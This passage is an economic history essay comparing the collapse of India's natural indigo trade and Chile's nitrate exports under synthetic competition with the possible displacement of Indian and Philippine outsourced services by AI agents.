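# Synthetic substitution shocks and the exposure of services-exporting economies to AI

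## What a substitution shock is and which economies sell cognitive services

Many countries earn much of their foreign currency from one or two exports. A substitution shock is a lasting loss of those earnings, caused by buyers switching to a manufactured product from elsewhere that does the same job. India lost its indigo trade to a German synthetic dye, and Chile lost its nitrate income to fertiliser that factories made from nitrogen in the air. Countries that export office work may now face a similar loss. Indian firms write and maintain software for American banks, Filipino agents answer calls from American shoppers, and both countries use the earnings to pay for imports. An AI system running in a data centre in Virginia may be able to do some of that work instead, and the money spent on it would not pay wages in Bangalore or Manila.

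A country's cognitive services exports are the office, language, support and software tasks that its people do for clients in other countries. As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also answer customers' questions, process documents and translate speech as people talk, but they still make mistakes that someone has to catch.

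### Four ways to lose an export market

Boyce (1995), in *Jute, Polypropylene, and the Environment*, calculates that synthetic substitutes cut the rich market economies' consumption of natural raw materials by 48 per cent between 1963 and 1986. But export earnings also fall for other reasons, most of them temporary.

In a price slump, buyers still want the product but want less of it for a while, usually because their own economies are weak. The price recovers as growers plant less and buyers' incomes rise again. A new low-cost rival takes customers from existing exporters, but the market remains. The Philippines overtook India as the largest employer of call-centre staff about fifteen years ago (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*), and callers still reached a person in a lower-wage country. Wages in the rival country tend to rise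 as its industry grows, and the exporter that lost customers can cut its prices or improve its service. A tariff or a ban lasts as long as the law behind it, and governments can negotiate over it. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes India and the Philippines preparing to fight an American measure of this kind.

When a synthetic material replaces an export, the exporters normally lose that market permanently and cannot negotiate to get it back. Chemists still know how to make the synthetic, the owners of the new plant keep it running as long as the price covers fuel and wages, and buyers rebuild their machinery around the new material. A war can interrupt the loss by cutting buyers off from the factory for a few years, but ordinary business does not reverse it.

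Jute, the fibre used in sacks and carpet backing, illustrates the difference between a substitution shock and a slump. Between 1970 and 1992 its real price fell by roughly 70 per cent, yet Boyce reports that yearly imports by North America and western Europe dropped from 1.0 million tonnes to 52,000. In a slump, a discount that deep brings buyers back, but jute's buyers had moved to polypropylene, a plastic made from a by-product of oil refining. Jute never regained its price advantage, and in 1990 jute cloth in New York still cost 35 per cent more than the synthetic.

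Substitution is rarely the only cause of a fall in exports. Tariffs and quotas on jute sheltered Europe's new plastics industry, and Bangladesh's war of independence disrupted jute deliveries in 1971, just as polypropylene makers were looking for customers. An analyst who sees exports fall therefore has to find out what the buyers use now. If they use less of everything, or buy the same product from another country, the loss may well reverse.

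### How offshore services work

The trade depends on a wage gap. A client in a rich country pays for work at something closer to a poor country's wages, a practice economists call labour arbitrage. For most of the last century, a country had to put its cheap labour into goods such as shirts or radios to sell it abroad. Baldwin and Forslid (2020), in *Globotics and Development*, point out that digital communication lets a country export the labour directly.

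A bank in Ohio that needs people to answer calls about lost cards can hire an outsourcing firm that runs a call centre in Manila, which is called business process outsourcing (BPO). It can also open its own office there, called a global capability centre (GCC), and employ the staff itself. Baldwin and Forslid list HSBC, Citibank and JP Morgan among the companies with such offices in the Philippines, where staff handle accounting, payroll, legal and IT work for the rest of the group. Smaller clients hire freelancers through websites such as Upwork.

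Grigalashvili (2026), in *Call Center Outsourcing Cost Comparison for 2027*, estimates that a client typically pays $8 to $15 for an hour of an agent's time in the Philippines, $18 to $32 in Poland and $28 to $42 in the United States. The source is a vendor's blog and a rough guide at best, but its Philippine range is consistent with industry figures. IBPAP, the Philippine trade association, puts revenue in contact centres and business processing at $20,100 per worker, or about $10 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, which has to cover the agent, the supervisor, rent and profit. In the United States, the median customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in wages alone in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

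At the midpoint of each price range, the client saves about two-thirds by outsourcing to Manila. An AI agent of equal quality that cost the equivalent of $20 an hour would displace American staff but not Filipino staff. At $5 an hour, it would undercut both.

The effect of AI on an outsourcing firm's revenue also depends on how its contracts price the work. In Achar's *Outcome-based AI deals rising* (2026), Jorge Amar, chief executive of the French outsourcing company TP (formerly Teleperformance), describes the industry's traditional units as "price per call, price per ticket, price per position". If software lets one agent handle the calls that used to occupy two, the client's bill under an hourly or headcount contract halves as soon as the second agent goes. Under a price-per-call contract, the outsourcing firm keeps the saving, at least until the contract is up for renewal and a competitor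 offers a lower price. Some clients now pay for results instead, such as customers retained or debts recovered. These contracts bring in about 7 per cent of TP's revenue. Everest Group's *Outcome-based metrics* describes most current deals as hybrids, with a base fee plus bonuses and penalties.

Clients are asking for their share of the savings before their contracts come up for renewal. Jones (2026), in *Index Insider*, reports that outsourcing firms now promise larger headcount reductions than ever before to win contracts, and that contract values keep declining. Outsourcing firms have long promised cuts, but not at this speed.

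Jones also lists where work goes when a client leaves its outsourcing firm, including GCCs, software platforms and the client's own AI-assisted staff. These destinations have different effects on the exporting country. If a bank drops its contractor in Bangalore and opens its own office there, it still buys Indian labour, and the export continues in another form. If the bank instead gives the work to an AI agent at home, the export ends. A contractor's falling sales are therefore poor evidence of a substitution shock unless we know where the work went.

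### The main exporters

India sells mostly software and IT services. Computer services account for over two-thirds of its software services exports, according to FinTech BizNews' *Exports Of Software Services By Indian Companies Up By 7.3%* (2025), and BPO makes up most of the remainder. The Reserve Bank of India found that the United States took 52.9 per cent of these exports in 2024-25 and Europe 32.8 per cent. Baldwin and Forslid argue that India specialised in these services because it trained more engineers than its own industry could use, and because the bad roads and heavy regulation that held back its factories did little harm to services delivered electronically.

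The Philippines sells mostly customer support. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the whole industry at about 1.9 million workers in 2025, and IBPAP counts 1.68 million in contact centres and business processing. Clients came for a young workforce with good English, and from 1995 the government offered call-centre operators tax breaks in special economic zones. Filipino firms have since added medical coding, legal transcription, animation and game development.

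Other countries occupy smaller niches. Poland and parts of Latin America and the Caribbean sell support at prices between Philippine and American levels. Kenya has invested in call centres, content moderation and data labelling, and its government wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025). Since 2013, Rwanda has been building internet infrastructure to attract similar employers.

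Kenya and Rwanda are following a route that Baldwin and Forslid recommended with some optimism. Their thought experiment explicitly assumed that digital technology would make services much cheaper to trade without changing labour's share of their cost. Cheaper trade helps a country that sells labour, but AI agents reduce the labour that each service needs, which undermines the assumption that labour's share stays the same.

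### What decides the size of the loss

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Salt has a low elasticity, because people eat little more of it when its price falls, and holiday flights have a high one.

AI price deflation is the fall in what clients pay for the same service when AI reduces the labour in it. Its effect on revenue and work depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose AI cuts the labour in each support call by 20 per cent and the price falls by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy 10 per cent more calls, and both revenue and hours of work fall by 12 per cent (0.8 × 1.10 = 0.88). With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 30 per cent more, and both rise by 4 per cent. Revenue and hours rise only if the elasticity is above about one.

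Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks call centres are on the favourable side of that line. Rogelberg quotes Slok calling the industry's growth an instance of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption. The conjecture is reasonable, and the evidence for it is that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025. But most of those years came before generative AI, and firms may also have hired for reasons unrelated to cheaper calls, so the series is not enough to estimate an elasticity.

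A product's own price elasticity describes how buyers respond when they have no close alternative. Once a rival product appears, how closely it substitutes for the old one matters more. Petrol from two stations on the same road is a close substitute, so a penny's difference moves customers, whereas a train is a distant substitute for a car. Boyce cites a World Bank estimate from the early 1970s that a one per cent fall in the price of synthetics relative to jute cut jute consumption by 2.2 per cent. This figure measures the response to the ratio of the two prices, so it is not jute's own price elasticity. Later estimates for carpet backing were lower, at 0.35 in western Europe and 0.9 in Japan, perhaps because the buyers who had stayed with jute valued its resistance to slipping and tearing.

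Before a synthetic arrives, exporters of raw materials often feel safe and have some reason to. *Commodity Trade Matters* (Fally and Sayre, 2018) links the low price elasticity of demand for commodities to the difficulty of finding substitutes. A good synthetic removes that difficulty, so buyers who once accepted almost any price can switch to it.

The exporter's subsequent losses depend on whether its labour, land and capital can be put to other uses. A field that grew jute can grow rice next season, but a railway from a nitrate field to the coast has little else to carry. Even an easy switch can cost labourers work. Jute takes about 50 per cent more labour per acre than rice, according to Boyce, so a landowner who switches to rice keeps the land in use but needs about a third less hired labour.

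### Where a service differs from a dye

Indigo is a single molecule, so a dyer could test a sample of the synthetic and know what it would do to cloth. Customer support covers thousands of tasks, and one contract may include both password resets and disputes over life insurance claims. AI can take over the resets long before a client trusts it with the disputes, so an exporter is likely to lose its work task by task and to keep some of it for longer than a dye grower could. The losses may still come quickly. A chemical company had to build a plant before it could sell any dye, whereas AI Frontiers observes that putting an AI system to work on one more task costs almost nothing beyond the usage fees.

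People can also learn other work, and in this industry they have. The Philippines began with phone calls, and by about 2016 some 200,000 Filipinos held better-paid jobs in fields such as data analysis and legal research, according to a consultancy estimate that Baldwin and Forslid cite. This is the most encouraging difference, but retraining protects an exporter's workers only if the new work is harder for AI than the old. A planter who gave up indigo for another crop no longer had to compete with synthetic dye, whereas a call-centre agent who learns bookkeeping or basic programming moves into work that the same AI systems are also getting better at.

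An outsourcing firm can buy AI and sell the result, whereas synthetic indigo was no help to indigo growers. Morgan Lewis' *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026) describes AI as becoming "an operating layer inside outsourced services". Amar says that live translation of speech and text is bringing TP more work in India, because agents there can now serve customers whose languages they do not speak.

The country may still earn less from each sale, because most exporters will rent their AI from foreign companies and send part of their revenue abroad to pay for it. But lower costs also let them sell more. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this trade-off, which depends on how much of the cost saving the AI supplier keeps. If a task costs $10 by hand and almost nothing by AI agent, a supplier that keeps 66 per cent of the saving charges about $6.60, and the exporter gains $3.40. Using Brazil's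 accounts, and assuming that wages have already fallen to the lowest level workers will accept, Levy Yeyati finds that if suppliers keep more than about 66 per cent of the saving, further use of agents by exporters reduces domestic value added, the part of revenue that becomes wages, profits and taxes at home. For firms serving local customers the threshold is only about 15 per cent, because their extra use of agents brings in no foreign currency to pay the supplier. Levy Yeyati has no data on the share AI suppliers actually keep, which will depend a good deal on how many of them compete for an outsourcing firm's business.

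## How synthetic indigo ended India's natural indigo exports

Indigo is an unusually clear case of a substitution shock because German factories made the same blue molecule that India obtained from plants. British planters had produced the dye in Bengal since the 1780s, when the East India Company brought in experienced growers from the West Indies to supply Britain's expanding textile industry. According to Macmillan's *Global Trade*, the planters leased land from Indian landlords and coerced peasants into growing the crop. The peasants revolted in 1859, and most planters left the area. By the time synthetic indigo arrived, the industry had moved west to Bihar.

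An indigo plantation was part farm and part factory. Labourers steeped the cut leaves in a vat of water until they fermented, then ran the liquid into a second vat and beat it to mix in air, which made the blue dye sink to the bottom. They then boiled the dye, dried it and cut it into cakes for export. *Plantation science* (Kumar, 2007) describes how planters added steam pumps, steam-driven beating wheels and patented processes in the decades before 1897. One leading planter estimated the capital invested in the industry at £4.5 million by the end of the century.

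### From laboratory to market

The German chemist Adolf Baeyer began work on indigo in 1865 and by 1880 had made it in the laboratory by two routes. BASF and Hoechst, two German chemical companies, agreed to develop the process with him. In 1880 BASF brought out a compound that printers could turn into indigo on the cloth. It cost twice as much as natural indigo, and few printers wanted it.

Baeyer had worked out indigo's structure by 1883, but BASF and Hoechst still lacked a cheap, plentiful starting material. In 1890 Carl Heumann, a chemist in Zurich, found a route from naphthalene, which comes from coal tar, and both companies immediately bought the rights. After seven more years of development, BASF began selling synthetic indigo in July 1897, and Hoechst soon followed.

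BASF says it spent 17 years and 18 million gold marks developing the synthetic indigo that took over the trade. That sum was more than its share capital at the time, but less than a quarter of the value of an average year's natural indigo crop. Between 1880 and 1896, the world's natural indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as much as the combined sales of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories.

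The planters therefore had 17 years' warning. Their association hired no chemists and opened no laboratories in that time, and its secretary, T. R. Filgate, later conceded that they could be faulted for neglecting science before 1897. But they had seen several synthetic blues fail because none held its colour as well as indigo, so they had some reason to expect the next one to fail too.

### How far exports fell

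According to a widely repeated figure, India's indigo exports fell from 187,000 tons in 1895 to 11,000 tons in 1913. The history website *the chemical era* gives the figure in this form. The proportional drop is plausible, but the unit is almost certainly wrong.

Acreage and yields suggest that the export figures are in hundredweights rather than tons. *Agriculture in India*, a survey written around 1915, puts the area under indigo twenty years earlier at well over 1.25 million acres. Kumar gives an average yield in Bihar of eight seers an acre, or about 16.5 pounds of dye. At that yield, 1.25 million acres would produce about 20.6 million pounds, or 184,000 hundredweight (a hundredweight is 112 pounds, and twenty make a ton). A crop of 187,000 tons would have needed about 335 pounds an acre, some twenty times the actual yield. If the figures are in hundredweights, exports fell by 94 per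 cent, from about 9,350 tons to about 550.

According to the Indian government's trade reviews, indigo exports from Calcutta, the main port for Bihar's crop, fell to less than a fifth of their 1895-96 level within ten years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because 1895-96 was a peak and harvests varied with the weather. But the acreage also fell, and by about 1915 only 131,700 acres remained, roughly a tenth of the earlier area. More of that land was in Madras than in Bihar, and growers there apparently ploughed much of the crop into the soil as fertiliser.

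The numbers were easy to misread during the decline. In May 1903, nearly six years after synthetic indigo's launch, an article in the planters' trade newspaper concluded from low warehouse stocks that "the world's consumption has absorbed all kinds of indigo". It attributed the smaller Indian supply to the end of production in the districts of Lower Bengal. But stocks would also be low if growers were giving up faster than their customers were abandoning the natural dye.

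### Why buyers switched

Earlier synthetic blues were different substances that dyers used in place of indigo. Synthetic indigo was indigotin, the compound that makes natural indigo blue. Christopher Rawson, the planters' lead chemist, told them in 1901 that this changed the nature of the competition. Dyers could now buy a factory-made dye without giving up indigo's resistance to fading.

Synthetic indigo was also more predictable. Natural cakes averaged about 60 per cent indigotin, but the share varied with the district, the workmanship and the handling on the way to Europe, so buyers and sellers employed chemists to test the dye and settle its price. The German companies sold a paste with a fixed strength of 20 per cent.

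Cotton printers, the largest group of customers, cared most about purity and were the first to switch to synthetic indigo. Broad Oak, a leading printworks in northern England, received its first sample cask from BASF in August 1897. The last mention of natural indigo in its records dates from March 1900, and from then until the First World War it used only the German product.

Synthetic indigo's lower price caused the rest of the natural dye's decline. In a January 1907 letter quoted in Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* (2016), the London indigo broker Jules Karpeles wrote that a pound of the 20 per cent synthetic sold for 9 pence and a pound of 63 per cent natural indigo for 36 pence. Per pound of indigotin, the synthetic cost 45 pence and the natural dye 57 pence, about 27 per cent more. One planter later put the average gap in the years before the war at 35 per cent.

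### Cutting costs and raising yields

Planters first responded by cutting prices, which Macmillan says they did drastically but "to no avail". They could not easily offset the cuts by lowering wages, because the peasants were already restive, and Britain refused a protective tariff on free-trade grounds. London did require natural dye for naval uniforms, but the navy asked to use the cheaper synthetic and won permission in 1908.

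Research looked more promising, and between 1898 and 1904 the industry set up five laboratories and experimental stations in Bihar, staffed by chemists, a bacteriologist and botanists, most of them from Britain. By 1903 the government was paying for all the work. Kumar disputes an older view that the planters were hostile to science, and the record supports him, at least for the years after 1897.

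The chemists achieved little that a plantation could use. Rawson tried oxidising the liquid with ammonia instead of air, but the method was never used outside the laboratory. William Bloxam began his work in Bihar and finished it at the University of Leeds. His tests put the dye-forming compound at 0.6 per cent of the leaf's weight, double the accepted figure, which implied that the vats were losing a great deal of dye. The planters' association maintained that existing methods already extracted at least 70 per cent of the dye, and that better ones would add at most 15 per cent and require heavy capital spending. Even if Bloxam was right about the leaf, he had no practical way to recover the lost dye on a plantation.

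Plant breeding came closest to success. By 1903 researchers had found that Java indigo gave about 50 per cent more dye than the local plant, and planters began growing it the following year. Filgate said that the new variety and scientific methods together had halved the cost of production. But the German companies were lowering their costs too, and natural indigo remained more expensive than synthetic.

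Then the new crop failed. An insect pest struck in 1907, and from 1909 the plants wilted in large numbers, often before they set seed. The breeding programme stopped because it had no seed to select from, and the planters closed their research station in March 1913. Two botanists, Albert and Gabrielle Howard, later traced the wilting to waterlogged soil and grew healthy seed by sowing in August on high, well-drained land. *Agriculture in India* called the outlook "full of promise" because of this work, although a healthy crop still had to compete with the price of German synthetic indigo.

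### The claim that natural indigo was a better dye

Many planters denied that the synthetic was indigo at all. Keith MacDonald, one of their most active campaigners, wrote that "one might as well call albumen an egg or starch a potato". Natural indigo contained substances besides indigotin, including indirubin, which gives cloth a reddish sheen. The planters argued that these substances deepened the colour and helped fix it, and that a price based only on indigotin therefore undervalued their product.

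The planters tested the claim publicly at a textile mill in Cawnpore, in a trial reported in 1907. Their bacteriologist, Cyril Bergtheil, had matching pieces of woollen serge dyed in two vats containing equal amounts of indigotin, one from natural indigo and the other from BASF's synthetic. He reported that the natural dye gave a "considerably deeper" and richer shade every time. Because the planters had organised the trial and their own scientist ran it, the result needed independent confirmation. Alexander Playne, a Gloucestershire dyer, repeatedly offered to stage a public contest in Britain, but the synthetic's makers saw no need to take part.

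The claim was probably true of wool. Woollen dyers went on buying natural indigo for technical reasons, and others mixed a little into the synthetic to improve its fastness or add a coppery tinge. But for the trade as a whole, a richer shade had to be worth the extra money. At the 1907 prices, natural indigo had to produce about 27 per cent more colour from the same weight of indigotin to break even, and a mill owner could not tell from "considerably deeper" whether it did. Cotton printers, who had been the largest buyers, could also learn little from a test on wool.

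The planters also had trouble reaching anyone who would pay for the difference. Mills chose the dye, and most now bought it by its percentage of indigotin. People who wore the cloth could not tell which dye was in it, and MacDonald admitted that the public was "quite indifferent". The planters asked for a law requiring cloth makers to name the dye on the label, but the British government did not pass one. The planters were also paying chemists to remove impurities from the dye while telling customers that the impurities made it better.

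An outsourcing firm that sells calls with human agents as a premium service may face a similar difficulty, because the bank pays for the call but someone else hears it.

### The wartime revival

When war reduced German supplies to Britain in 1914, dyers there called for the revival of Indian indigo. But at a conference in Delhi in February 1915, the agricultural official Bernard Coventry presented figures showing that 90 per cent of the world's dyers and printers had switched to synthetic indigo. They now expected a standard paste, and Coventry proposed that India make one. The British government offered support only if the planters reorganised the whole industry within a year to produce it.

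Some planters doubted they could work together through a central factory, but they accepted the plan. Shipping costs soon became a problem. A paste with 20 per cent indigotin weighs three times as much as a 60 per cent cake holding the same amount of dye, and freight rates were rising sharply. The organisers moved the paste-making to England, where dyers liked the first samples. In 1918-19 bad weather ruined much of Bihar's crop and the price in Calcutta jumped, so the planters sold their indigo there and sent none to London.

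Indian growers and manufacturers also produced indigo. An MP asked in the House of Commons whether they were now a more important source than the planters, and how a committee on which the planters had a representative would protect their interests (Hansard, 1916). Austen Chamberlain, the minister responsible for India, replied that he had no information on the area the planters' association controlled.

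British companies had meanwhile taken over Hoechst's plant in England and begun making synthetic indigo. Once they could supply the home market, official interest in the Indian dye faded. The war had cut buyers off from German factories, but they still preferred working with synthetic indigo and returned to it as soon as they could get it. According to Kumar (2012), the natural industry's optimism lasted only until the end of the war.

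### Planters, labourers and peasants

Investors took the first and most visible losses. Gillanders, Arbuthnot and Co., a firm that had financed scores of indigo factories, offered its last factory for sale in 1906 at a tenth of its value. Some planters went home to Britain or moved elsewhere in the empire, and many returned their land rights to the Indian landlords they had acquired them from.

Planters who stayed grew sugar, tobacco and flax alongside a smaller area of indigo, and investors turned some of the old indigo factories into sugar factories. The planters' association dropped the word "indigo" from its name in 1905. Between 1908 and 1913 a Belgian expert showed that flax could earn about 60 rupees an acre in Bihar, but planters thought its price was too uncertain to risk capital on another new industry. Even so, planters with land, credit and management experience could recover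 some of their losses.

The labourers who worked the vats had much less to fall back on. Kumar writes from the planters' side and does not count the jobs lost. Sugar factories and tobacco growers may have hired some of these workers, but they were not obliged to. Landless labourers who relied on the indigo season for cash lost that income and gained no field to replant, so they probably had the clearest loss among Indians.

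Peasants who grew the crop were in a different position, because many had never wanted to grow it. Planters generally made them put indigo on their best land, where other crops would have paid more. Kumar cites the economic historian Indrajit Ray, who found that after 1830 the industry brought Indians an overall financial loss. When a crop leaves its growers poorer, they can benefit from losing the export market even as the country's exports collapse. This is less likely to apply in Manila or Bangalore, where most people took outsourcing jobs because they paid better than the alternatives.

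### How planters in Champaran passed on their losses

Whether peasants gained from indigo's decline depended on how much they had to pay to stop growing it. In Champaran, a district of Bihar, a rule called *tinkathia* obliged many tenants to plant indigo on three-twentieths of their land. The planters leased the right to collect rent in these villages from large landowners, chiefly the Bettiah estate.

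Once synthetic indigo had made the natural dye unprofitable, planters had little use for this obligation, but tenants still wanted to be rid of it, so planters could charge to release them. Planters with permanent leases commonly did so in return for a higher rent, known as *sharahbeshi*. On temporary leases, where a later leaseholder would have collected the higher rent, planters tended to demand a lump sum, called *tawan*, which tenants often had to borrow to pay. Through these charges, planters passed part of their losses from synthetic competition on to the tenants who had grown the indigo.

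This could cancel the tenant's gain. Suppose a family rents four acres at three rupees an acre and has to keep 0.6 of an acre under indigo. If the planter gave up the indigo without raising the rent, the family would keep everything it gained by switching crops. If he raised the rent by half, the family would pay six rupees more each year and come out ahead only if the freed land earned over ten rupees an acre more under another crop than it did under indigo.

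Tenants brought these complaints to Mohandas Gandhi, who arrived in Champaran in April 1917 and began collecting their statements. The provincial government appointed a committee of inquiry that summer and made Gandhi a member. The committee's settlement, which became law in 1918, abolished the obligation to grow indigo. It also cut the rent increases by 20 to 26 per cent, depending on the estate, and provided for refunding a quarter of the lump-sum payments.

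Tenants won the right to choose their crops, a substantial gain after decades of compulsion. But the planters kept about three-quarters of what they had charged tenants for release from growing indigo. The growers most likely to have gained from synthetic indigo were those whose planters had left or had let them stop growing the crop without charge, provided the next landlord did not raise the rent instead.

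## How Chile lost its nitrate income

Nitrate made up most of Chile's exports, whereas indigo was one of many Indian exports. Farmers use sodium nitrate, also called saltpetre, as fertiliser, and chemists turn it into explosives. The only very large natural deposits lie in a part of the Atacama Desert that Chile took from Peru and Bolivia in a war between 1879 and 1883. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

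At its peak, nitrate made up more than three-quarters of Chile's exports and provided over half of its state revenue, according to *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026). But the industry employed only 44,498 workers in 1919, about 3.3 per cent of the national labour force, by the count used in *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016). They dug a salty ore called caliche in the northern provinces of Tarapacá and Antofagasta and dissolved the nitrate out of it at works scattered across the desert. Most of the companies' head offices and bankers were far to the south, in Santiago and Valparaíso.

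### How factories took the market

BASF, which had helped end India's indigo trade, began making ammonia from the nitrogen in air in 1913. Fritz Haber had invented the process and Carl Bosch adapted it for factories. Farmers could use the ammonia in fertilisers such as ammonium sulphate, and Wilhelm Ostwald's method turned it into nitric acid for explosives.

By then nitrate already competed with ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser made from the ammonia that coke ovens and gasworks gave off as a by-product. In 1913 the world produced 1.46 million tonnes of ammonium sulphate, compared with 2.77 million tonnes of Chilean nitrate.

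Wartime demand hid the threat that synthetic nitrogen posed to Chile's exports. Germany, Chile's largest customer, had bought 37.9 per cent of its nitrate exports in 1912, but the British blockade ended those purchases by 1915, and German factories made the nitrogen instead. Meanwhile, the Allies bought nitrate for shells. Explosives rose from about a fifth of nitrate's use to nearly four-fifths, and Chile's exports reached a record of almost 3 million tonnes in 1916.

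Demand for explosives ended with the war, and the German market did not return. The number of works exporting nitrate fell from 111 in November 1918 to 20 the following May. Producers formed an association to fix prices, and nitrate briefly sold for $86.50 a tonne in 1920. But buyers had overstocked, and sales soon collapsed again. From 1922 the price never rose above $50 a tonne.

González Miranda and colleagues measure each crisis by comparing its worst year with the last good year before it:

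| Crisis | Output | Export tonnage | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–15 | −37% | −33% | −17% |
| 1918–19 | −43% | −69% | −22% |
| 1920–22 | −58% | −60% | −45% |
| 1925–27 | −36% | −34% | −23% |
| 1929–33 | −87% | −92% | −86% |

In the first four crises, companies cut their workforce by less than their output, perhaps because they expected to need the workers again. In the last crisis, they cut both by almost the same proportion.

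Alejandro Bertrand, a Chilean nitrate expert, had been warning about synthetic competition since 1910. In 1921 he complained that people in the industry called every crisis "transitory" and waited for pre-war conditions to return. Their view had some basis, because sales had recovered after each previous fall. Workers also hoped for a recovery. In January 1921 a labour newspaper in the north assured its readers that the German synthetic product could not supply Europe's fields.

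### When the loss happened

Chilean economists writing in the 1950s dated the end of the nitrate era to the Great Depression, and most historians have followed them. González Miranda and colleagues put the turning point at 1919 to 1922, when Chile lost the German market for good and synthetic nitrogen became established. Others choose 1928, when German synthetic nitrate went on general sale. That date probably refers to synthetic nitrate specifically, since factories had been selling other synthetic nitrogen fertilisers for years. One Chilean economist thought the Germans were already undercutting natural nitrate by 1922.

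Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Nitrate's share of world nitrogen fertiliser output fell from 54.7 per cent in 1913 to 23.9 per cent in 1922. The 1922 figure exaggerates the trend because that was a slump year, but the share did not recover. *La COSACH y la crisis de la industria salitrera* (González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán, 2021) puts Chile's output in 1929–30 at 500,000 tonnes of nitrate and the rest of the world's at 2.6 million. These are almost certainly tonnes of nitrogen, because Chile had exported 2.4 million tonnes of nitrate in 1924–25 and nitrogen makes up only about 16 per cent of nitrate's weight. If so, Chile had about a sixth of the market.

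Chile's decline is harder to see in its export tonnage. Exports fell from 2.9 million tonnes in 1918 to 0.9 million in 1919, but they recovered most of that loss by 1924–25 and were exceptionally high in 1929. The world was using much more nitrogen, so Chile could sell nearly as much as before while its rivals met the additional demand. Chile lost its power over the market around 1919 to 1922 and most of its nitrate income after 1929. A country that exports office work could similarly misread its export figures if demand is growing and AI meets most of the increase.

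Sources also conflict on the size of the final collapse. Rodríguez-Morales cites a fall in prices of more than 90 per cent, which would mean less than $9 a tonne if measured from the 1920 peak and less than $5 if measured from the later 1920s. Bertrand had earlier estimated that getting a ton to the ship's side cost about £7 9s, or roughly $36. Producers sometimes sell below cost, but they are unlikely to have sold at a seventh of it. The 90 per cent figure fits the 92 per cent fall in export tonnage much better, and may describe tonnage or total earnings instead of prices.

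*The Demographic Consequences of the End of Chile's Nitrate Boom, c.1907–1940* argues that nitrate output did not fall substantially. That cannot be right for the crisis years, when output fell by 87 per cent, but it may be defensible over a longer period, since production revived after 1933 and, according to the article, stayed high until the 1960s.

### How much the Depression explains

Copper exports give a rough way to separate the effect of the Depression from that of synthetic fertiliser, which could not reduce demand for copper. Wikipedia's *Great Depression in Chile* reports that total exports fell from $279 million in 1929 to $35 million in 1932. Nitrate had accounted for about half of exports in the years before, so everything else, chiefly copper, earned around $140 million in 1929. Those other exports could have earned no more than $35 million in 1932, even if nitrate earned nothing,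 so they fell by at least three-quarters.

The Depression explains much of the suddenness of nitrate's losses, and could have caused most of the immediate losses even without competition from German synthetic nitrogen. But copper output in the north later grew while nitrate never regained its old position, so the synthetic competition explains why the loss lasted.

Chile's losses from synthetic nitrogen and from the Depression cannot be separated precisely because each cause strengthened the other. Governments short of foreign currency built their own nitrogen plants and protected them with tariffs and quotas, which kept Chilean nitrate out after demand revived. Without the Depression, Chile would probably have kept losing market share but still exported a large tonnage for some years more.

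### The export tax

A country that dominates a market can make foreigners pay much of an export tax, because buyers with no other supplier have to accept the higher price. Economists call the rate that brings the exporting country the largest gain the optimum export tax. In the standard model, this rate, as a share of the price foreign buyers pay, equals one divided by the price elasticity of demand for that country's exports.

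That elasticity rises as rivals grow. If *s* is the country's market share, *d* the elasticity of world demand and *r* the percentage by which rivals expand output when the price rises by one per cent, the elasticity the country faces is (*d* + (1 − *s*) × *r*) ÷ *s*. Suppose *d* and *r* are both 1. With 80 per cent of the market, the elasticity is 1.5 and the country's best tax is 67 per cent of the price. With 20 per cent of the market, the elasticity is 9 and the best tax is 11 per cent. The best tax falls sooner if rivals can expand easily. If *r* is 5, a country that still has half the market should charge only about 14 per cent.

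Chile charged a fixed export duty on nitrate by weight and did not change it. In 1917, when nitrate sold for $66 a tonne, export duties were about 18 per cent of the value of all shipments from the two nitrate provinces. At $50 a tonne, the same duty would have taken about 23 per cent. Companies' costs were also rising because the ore was getting poorer. The ore in use was about half nitrate when Chile set the duty but under 17 per cent by 1919, so companies had to dig and process about three times as much rock for each tonne they sold.

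Lüders and Wagner (2003), in *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance*, argue that the duty stayed unchanged because the treasury depended on it. A cut would have reduced revenue at once, while the benefit of a stronger industry would have come years later, perhaps under another government. The duty provided 68 per cent of state revenue in 1894 and still 50 per cent in 1920. Officials also had to guess how much market power Chile would have in future, and the experts disagreed. In 1918 an anonymous author published a book ridiculing Bertrand's warnings.

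Lüders and Wagner think the duty was too high from 1910 onwards and that a lower one might have saved the industry. Harris doubts this in *Does the case of the Chilean nitrate boom support activist or deterministic interpretations* (2024), because the companies had invested little in the preceding twenty years and might have kept the money. Output per worker fell by 20 per cent between 1894 and 1920. Most works still used the Shanks process, and one engineer told producers in 1919 that it had become almost a religion. The process needed a lot of labour and wasted much of the nitrate in poor ore.

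Harris's objection is good, but it applies mainly to an unconditional tax cut. The government could have given tax relief only to companies that invested in new plant, or taxed small and medium-sized companies more lightly, as Bertrand proposed. Neither policy would have restored Chile's monopoly. They might have kept more works open through the 1920s, but the government would have had a smaller budget.

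### The COSACH rescue

Pablo Ramírez, who became finance minister in 1927, tried to reorganise the industry around the Guggenheims, an American mining family whose new plants could process low-grade ore. He also negotiated with the European makers of synthetic nitrogen. The Chileans accepted a common price, but synthetic nitrogen cost less to make and transport, so the German producers earned more on each sale.

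In July 1930 Congress created the Compañía de Salitres de Chile, or COSACH, to combine the producers in one company. The state received half of its 30 million shares, and two companies linked to the Guggenheims received 35 per cent between them. The state gave COSACH access to state ore reserves and abolished the export duty on its nitrate. In return, COSACH promised the treasury 666 million pesos. González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán describe this as a yearly payment for four years, but it was probably the total, because 666 million a year would have been more than a fifth of the company's capital.

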